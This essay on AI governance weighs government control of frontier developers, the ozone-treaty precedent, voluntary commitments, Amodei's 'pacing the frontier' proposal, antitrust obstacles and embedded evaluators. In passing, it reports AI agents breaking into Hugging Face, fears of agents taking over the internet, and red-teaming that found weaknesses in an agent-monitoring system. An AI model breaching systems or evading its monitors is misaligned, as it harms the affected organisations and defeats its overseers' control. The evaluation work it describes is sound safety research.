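The Fable 5 order is strong evidence that a determined government can control a leading developer. Within a day, it cut off customers worldwide from a major product. Chinese leaders have shown similar power. Their crackdown between 2020 and 2023 cut trillions of dollars from the value of technology companies, and Alibaba split into six units (*Silicon Sovereigns*). So the two governments whose consent matters most to a treaty both appear able to make their companies comply with one.

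But the June order restricted who could use finished models, whereas a treaty cap would require the government to stop training. To stop a training run, a government would first have to find out about it, and in June the warning came from researchers at another company.

The legal basis was also weak. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but according to a Harvard Law Review essay, it is doubtful that this covers answers a model has not yet produced. The administration had itself rescinded a rule that would have put some model weights on the list of controlled items. Just Security argues that Trump's June order could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without a statute to support it. A law passed to implement a treaty could provide that support, which is one reason Congress matters.

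Other countries would also need to see the rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds and deadlines, from discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. She notes that the government has long published the technical limits in export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its testing methods secret. China could not rely on a secret American framework to restrain American companies, because it would not know what the framework required or whether officials had made an exception.

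A government that can punish companies at will can also use that power to favour some over others. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June order had less to do with safety than with the administration's feud with Anthropic, which began when the company tried to restrict how the armed forces used its models. That motive is hard to prove, but even the suspicion would be damaging under a treaty, since other parties might expect the government to enforce the rules only against companies it disliked.

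Chesterman's claim therefore needs correcting, because the United States and China have the leverage, and developers mainly influence whether those governments want to use it. The June order suggests that this willingness can change quickly, since an administration that had promised to leave the industry alone intervened as soon as it saw a security threat.

Kim thinks governments can set terms for a technology without leading its development. In the 1990s they did this for genetically modified crops by deciding which ones could enter the food supply and who had to prove they were safe. This suggests that governments could also set rules for releasing AI models. The example is less useful for models that could be dangerous during testing, as OpenAI's were when they broke into Hugging Face.

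### Why DuPont changed its mind

The ozone treaty is the best-known case of an industry accepting limits on its own product. DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, the chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, the company disputed the science but promised to stop production if the evidence became convincing. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, while many European producers continued to sell them. In 1980 DuPont helped found a lobby group to oppose further rules. The company also cut back its research on substitutes because Ronald Reagan's election made new regulation look unlikely.

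DuPont changed position in two steps. The first came in September 1986, when it supported an international limit on CFCs. By then scientists had discovered the ozone hole, and a lawsuit was forcing the US government to decide whether to regulate further. DuPont preferred a treaty to another American law because a treaty would also bind its foreign competitors. It also said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

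The treaty governments signed a year later required CFC production to fall by half. In early March 1988, DuPont's chief executive was still telling senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Industry neither blocked the Montreal Protocol nor led the way to it. DuPont supported a treaty once it expected regulation anyway, and accepted a full phase-out only after governments had agreed on large cuts. Britain's main producer, ICI, resisted for longer.

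| Condition | CFCs, 1986–88 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | About five years away, and the same companies could sell them | None for a more capable model, though existing models could stay on sale |
| Equal rules for competitors | A treaty would bind the main foreign producers | Possible only if China joins and others can check its compliance |
| Share of the business at risk | About 2% of DuPont's revenue | Most of the business for OpenAI and Anthropic, much less for Google |
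| Threat of national rules | Strong in the United States | Growing in the United States, and already law in the EU |

The most important difference from the CFC case is that AI developers have no substitute to sell. A cap on training would take away the product they expect to sell next, and nothing else would earn them as much. But DuPont's research into CFC substitutes slowed when it thought regulation was unlikely and picked up when rules seemed to be coming. If AI developers believed that a cap was coming, they might similarly put more money into specialised models for medicine or engineering, or into better uses for existing models. These would not fully replace a more capable general model, but they could offset some of the revenue lost by giving it up.

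Developers may be more willing to accept rules that also bind their foreign competitors. American developers often argue that restrictions at home would hand the lead to China, and a verified treaty would weaken that argument considerably. Some developers might also gain from common rules. *The Tragedy of AI Governance* suggests that large companies call for regulation partly because it can strengthen their position and raise competitors' costs. DuPont had a similar interest in limits on CFCs because it expected to do well in the market for substitutes. Negotiators can use such motives to win support for a treaty, but they should be suspicious of rules that only the largest developers can afford to follow.

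For incident reporting and safety tests, conditions are much closer to those of 1986, because developers could keep selling their models and their rivals would face similar costs.

### Should companies have a seat?

If developers have this much influence anyway, governments could bring it into the open by inviting them to negotiate. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI developer Inflection, make this case in *The AI power paradox* (2023), an essay for Foreign Affairs. They argue that governments neither understand nor control AI, so an agreement without the companies that do is bound to fail. They want companies to take part in summits and sign any agreements on AI. Consulting developers early should also make the relationship more cooperative and avoid harsher regulation later.

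Bremmer and Suleyman would give companies fewer rights than states. Governments would always keep a final veto and would decide some matters alone. Scientists, trade unions and civil society groups would also take part. Bremmer and Suleyman also warn governments to guard against regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

Their description of the problem is partly out of date. In June 2026 one government controlled a developer effectively without giving it a seat. Their point about knowledge is stronger, as the cryptography findings showed, but governments can get information from companies without letting them negotiate. They can require disclosure by law, call witnesses and hire engineers. Suleyman also had an obvious interest in the proposal, since his company would have been a candidate for a seat.

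The more basic objection to including developers in treaty negotiations is about legitimacy. Voters cannot remove a company's board as they can an elected government that signs a bad treaty. Even an undemocratic state has duties to its whole population, while a developer answers mainly to its owners. The companies taking part would also be today's leaders, who could favour rules that keep out new competitors. Signing a treaty would not make a company a party to it under the Vienna Convention, so governments would need national laws or separate contracts to make the company's promises enforceable.

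Excluding companies from negotiations does not prevent capture, however. *The Tragedy of AI Governance* notes that some companies have used governments as proxies, and France and Germany defended their developers' interests in Brussels even though those developers had no vote. If companies had official seats, the public could at least see what they were asking for. Chesterman thinks states could either bring these powerful companies into negotiations or break them up. He thinks breaking them up fits existing institutions better, though it could be costly. Smaller developers would have less political influence, but there would be more of them to inspect.

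International law has precedents for both including companies in treaty-making and keeping them out. At the International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, each country sends four delegates, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. All four can vote on the text of a treaty, but only states can ratify it. The 2003 tobacco treaty instead requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. Tobacco companies had spent decades hiding the harm their product did, and governments did not need their help to reduce smoking. The labour model suits AI better because developers have useful knowledge that governments lack, but its fairness depends on workers also having a vote.

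The AI for Good Global Commission, launched at the UN's AI for Good summit in July 2026, has more than 40 members, including heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. It has no members from civil society or universities, Stokel-Walker reports. An open letter to Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's telecommunications agency, protested that "AI governance cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed the letter, argued that groups working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear when AI harms those people.

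The commission's defenders can reply that it does not make rules and that it needs companies because they own the technology. Civil society groups also took part in the wider Geneva meetings. But a body that decides which problems deserve attention can influence later negotiations, and critics already thought the industry had too much control over the agenda. Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now complained that the summit had spent a week listening to companies explain what "good" means.

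The ozone treaty suggests a more limited role for companies. Its parties set up panels of experts, many of them engineers from the industries that used CFCs, to advise on which substitutes worked and how quickly factories could switch, but governments decided on the limits. A similar panel for AI could include developers' engineers alongside independent researchers, who would need enough access to models to challenge the companies' claims.

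## Can developers' own commitments stand in for a treaty?

A treaty could take years to negotiate and ratify, but a developer can change how it trains models within days. Several developers have therefore made voluntary commitments, which are public promises about their conduct that no law required them to make. Courts can rarely enforce these commitments. American regulators can act against a company whose public claims deceive its customers, but the company can avoid this by rewriting the promise. Commitments also do not cover rivals that have not made them.

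A developer's own commitment also offers little protection against a change of mind. Most treaties require a state to give months of notice before leaving, but a company can drop a promise without notice. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy has allowed the company to loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### Promises from 2023 and 2024

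In July 2023 seven American companies made eight commitments to the White House, including promises to test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft. In July 2024 Apple became the sixteenth company to join, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

The best study of this record is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and graded all sixteen companies on what they publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

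These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also get zero. The sixteen include companies such as Adobe and Salesforce that do not build frontier models, so the average is a poor guide to the leading developers. Even so, a rival or a foreign government can judge only from the public record, and most companies had published nothing about how they secure their model weights.

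At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. Each framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. In February 2025, METR, a US non-profit that tests frontier models, posted a list of such policies that named eight companies, none of them Chinese. Each company chose its own thresholds, so it could keep its promise by setting them high.

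### The plan to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive made a more ambitious proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

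Amodei had seen little point in the calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models are far more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products.
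2. **Coordination among companies in democracies.** Developers agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. For example, a model that can break into software at a certain success rate might have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer could continue.
3. **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with China and others, as far as they can verify them. The Indian Express reports that Amodei would start with narrow ones, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later add a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

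A single company can take the first step, and Anthropic did so immediately. The second step requires cooperation from its competitors and probably the US government. Only the third step resembles the treaty that this plan might replace, and Amodei offers no way to take it without China's consent.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he turned to American law and proposed five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains what each would require of frontier developers:

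- assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents
- submit models to tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with regulators able to block training, internal use or release
- admit embedded evaluators
- wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next ones, except for safety work
- stop training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match

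The waiting period is the most original of these. It would matter little while a new generation takes many months to build. But if AI cut that time to a few days, a 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four generations a year in which each model helped build the next. The weak point is the phrase "much more capable", because a developer could advance in steps too small to trigger the wait. The last principle has the problems of any capability threshold, and Amodei proposed no values for it.

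### What the companies have done since

According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the September proposals on the day they appeared. Endorsing the aim required very little of them, and what they did next varied.

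Anthropic has done the most. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and has postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI adds that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than a hundred others. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost and a fairly weak source, reports that Anthropic also keeps each new frontier model out of research on its successors for 14 days. That is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants from Congress and would allow 26 generations a year.

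OpenAI had paused some training after the Hugging Face breach, including work on its next Astra model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In September, OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit independent evaluators. Both companies have kept releasing frontier models, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno points out, and argue that pacing never meant stopping. Anthropic released two in November. Freedom Bunker reports that the company is now holding back further general releases until it gets better at detecting misuse.

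Google's conduct looks least like a slowdown. In September, one of its managers spoke of seeing early signs of AI improving itself. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Google, SpaceXAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* lists the four layers of control they promised: internal safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the ceremony but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

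The accord is a reasonable list of safety practices, but a company could follow all of it while speeding up, so it helps much more with Amodei's first step than with his second.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

In July, employees of the leading developers had warned in a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. The organisers reported 1,171 signatures. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior figures at Meta and Google DeepMind.

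The petition asked only for the ability to slow down, which helped it attract people who disagree about whether to do so. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders would welcome the ability to slow down, but weaker evidence that their employers would use it.

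In the United States, competition law could make it illegal for AI companies to agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh such an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could put a joint pause in that category. A safety motive might not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defense for an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding.

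The risk depends on how the pause works. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, describe four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead's analysis suggests the following legal risks:

| Version | Who decides on a pause | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
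| Joint agreement | The developers, by rules they accept in advance | High |
| Shared auditor | An auditor that contracts separately with each developer | Lower than a joint agreement, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Legal duty | The legislature | Mostly removed |

Felstead points out that the features that would make a joint pause credible, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for defecting, would also prove to a court that an illegal agreement existed. The companies would face private lawsuits as well as regulators, and plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

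The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's essay. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, arguing that a slowdown would reduce the value of what they pay for. They will have to show that the companies made a deal, and executives publicly praising the same essay is not obviously a deal. The case could still discourage others, because the companies' lawyers will now consider how a judge might interpret every joint statement.

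CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Both could be right, since exchanging safety information is different from agreeing on how fast to develop AI. A 2014 policy statement by US regulators already accepts the sharing of technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that this is a good model for sharing reports of vulnerabilities and incidents, but that agreements on release dates or the pace of development come much closer to violating antitrust law.

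Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be suspicious of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by October, companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A law requiring every frontier developer to slow down would be simpler, because complying with it would not be a conspiracy.

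**Investors.** Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November, after warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This gives them more legal freedom to delay a model than directors of an ordinary company such as Alphabet, Google's parent. But shareholders can still sell, and a developer that falls behind may struggle to pay for its next data centre. Holland & Knight list directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks of a pacing agreement. A legal duty on all developers would largely deal with this risk too, because directors would no longer be choosing to give up profit.

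Amodei called even his company's six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He says they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but at most about a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. American developers could therefore slow down together for much longer than any of them could alone, but Chinese companies outside the agreement would eventually catch up.

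**Doubts about compliance.** Each company would also need to know that the others had slowed down. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* noted in June that a verifiable pause would require agreed limits, a body with authority to call it, and ways to confirm that rivals had stopped, and that none of these existed. Embedded evaluators could provide some of that confirmation.

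| Barrier | What the US government could do alone | What would need other states |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Require the slowdown by law or grant an exemption | Similar assurances abroad, since EU law also covers agreements that limit technical development |
| Investors | Bind every American developer equally | Little |
| Rivals outside the deal | Bind American rivals and slow Chinese ones with chip controls | China's agreement to restrain its own developers |
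| Doubts about compliance | Give evaluators a legal right of access in the United States | Access to Chinese developers and data centres |

Congress could thus remove most of what stops American companies from slowing down together. Getting companies in other countries to slow down with them is much harder, because it faces the same obstacles as a treaty.

### Can an evaluator inside a company be independent?

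Anthropic's evaluators are meant to have desks, access badges, company laptops and much the same permissions as its internal risk teams. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The evaluators could learn far more this way than by testing a finished model, because they would see how the company trains and monitors it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the comparison with banks fails because bank supervisors are there by law, backed by the threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If developers paid them, they would depend on the developers. But many would soon apply for jobs at the company if they earned a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn. As a warning, he cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before its collapse in 2001.

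Outside funding can reduce the pay problem. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its published work also shows that outsiders can make useful discoveries. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a researcher from another organisation, had also found new weaknesses.

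These were short visits to agreed parts of the companies. Karpf's stronger point is that an evaluator who finds a problem can report it but cannot make the company fix it, and can stay only as long as the company allows. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. That concern is understandable, since METR itself disclosed two security incidents this year, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

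A dispute at OpenAI also raised the question of what employees may tell an evaluator. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

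The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to control what information it shares, even with a trusted evaluator. But evaluators rely on staff to tell them where to look, and staff who do not know which conversations might get them fired will probably say less. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report serious risks to officials or within their company, but it does not cover conversations with METR. Developers could help by publishing what employees may tell evaluators. A law protecting those conversations would be better, because the company could not withdraw it.

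### Who would gain from a slower race

Karpf accepts that Amodei's fears are sincere but argues that each of his proposals also benefits Anthropic, which was winning the race when he made them. A slowdown tends to keep companies in their current positions, and common rules may resemble what Anthropic already does. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a small group of companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

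The November essay answers some of this criticism. The rules would apply only to frontier developers, not to smaller companies. States could go further than federal law in most areas, a change from the draft bill that Anthropic had circulated, and compliance would not protect a developer from lawsuits. Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Karpf's charge that Amodei wants the industry to police itself therefore doesn't fit this essay well. Karpf's point about the order of the race still holds, since a company that reaches the frontier later would face rules that the leaders did not face on the way up. That is a better argument for letting a public agency set the thresholds than for having no thresholds.

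Others think Amodei asks for far too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

Chinese state media attacked that reasoning. The Global Times called the September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance, as the newsletter writer Alberto Romero reports. China Daily compared the plan to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

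The charge is partly correct, because Amodei says openly that he wants to preserve the American lead. He supports tighter chip controls and argues that widening that lead over the next three to five years could make both sides readier to negotiate limits, though Beijing would then bargain from weakness. The reply is that his third step does include China, and that American companies will not slow down if doing so would give China the lead. Each government can therefore present the plan as proof of the other's bad faith, which makes it a poor opening offer for a treaty even if it is sensible policy for American companies.

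Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins, and dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. But seventeen days after Amodei's essay, he signed the accord on audits and internal controls. His refusal rules out, for now, a federal law limiting the speed of AI development, but the government still encourages the outside checks that such a limit would need.

### A step towards law or a substitute for it?

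The White House accord leaves open whether its measures should later become law. Supporters hope voluntary commitments will show what works and make legislation easier, while critics fear these commitments give governments an excuse to wait. Both have happened in other industries.

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled oil onto British and French beaches. Tanker owners responded with a voluntary agreement to pay for cleaning up spills, and the agreement took effect in October 1969. A month later, governments adopted a treaty that made owners liable for spill damage, but it did not enter into force until 1975. The voluntary agreement operated in the meantime and came to cover nearly all of the world's tankers. The owners ended it in 1997, after enough states had joined the treaties that replaced it.

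European carmakers show the opposite. In 1998 they promised the European Commission that they would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, and the EU held off legislating. The 2008 average was about 154 grams. In 2009 the EU passed a law with a target of 130 grams by 2015 and fines for missing it. The industry met that target two years early, although cars emitted more on the road than in the laboratory tests. The promise probably delayed effective rules by about a decade.

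The tanker owners made their promise while governments were already working on a treaty, and insurance could spread the cost. The carmakers' promise took the place of a law, and missing the target had no automatic consequence. Internationally, frontier AI currently looks more like the carmakers' case, because no treaty negotiations are under way. Within the United States, it is somewhere in between, because several bills are before Congress. Governments could reduce the risk of delay by passing a binding rule now and suspending it for as long as developers meet published targets.

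Making promises binding can also change what companies are willing to promise. California's 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, much like those the companies had promised in Seoul. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the law and kept its own policy separate. Companies have good reason to promise less when a court might enforce the promise, so a treaty would probably produce narrower commitments than the best developers now make voluntarily, though it would also apply them to developers that have promised nothing.
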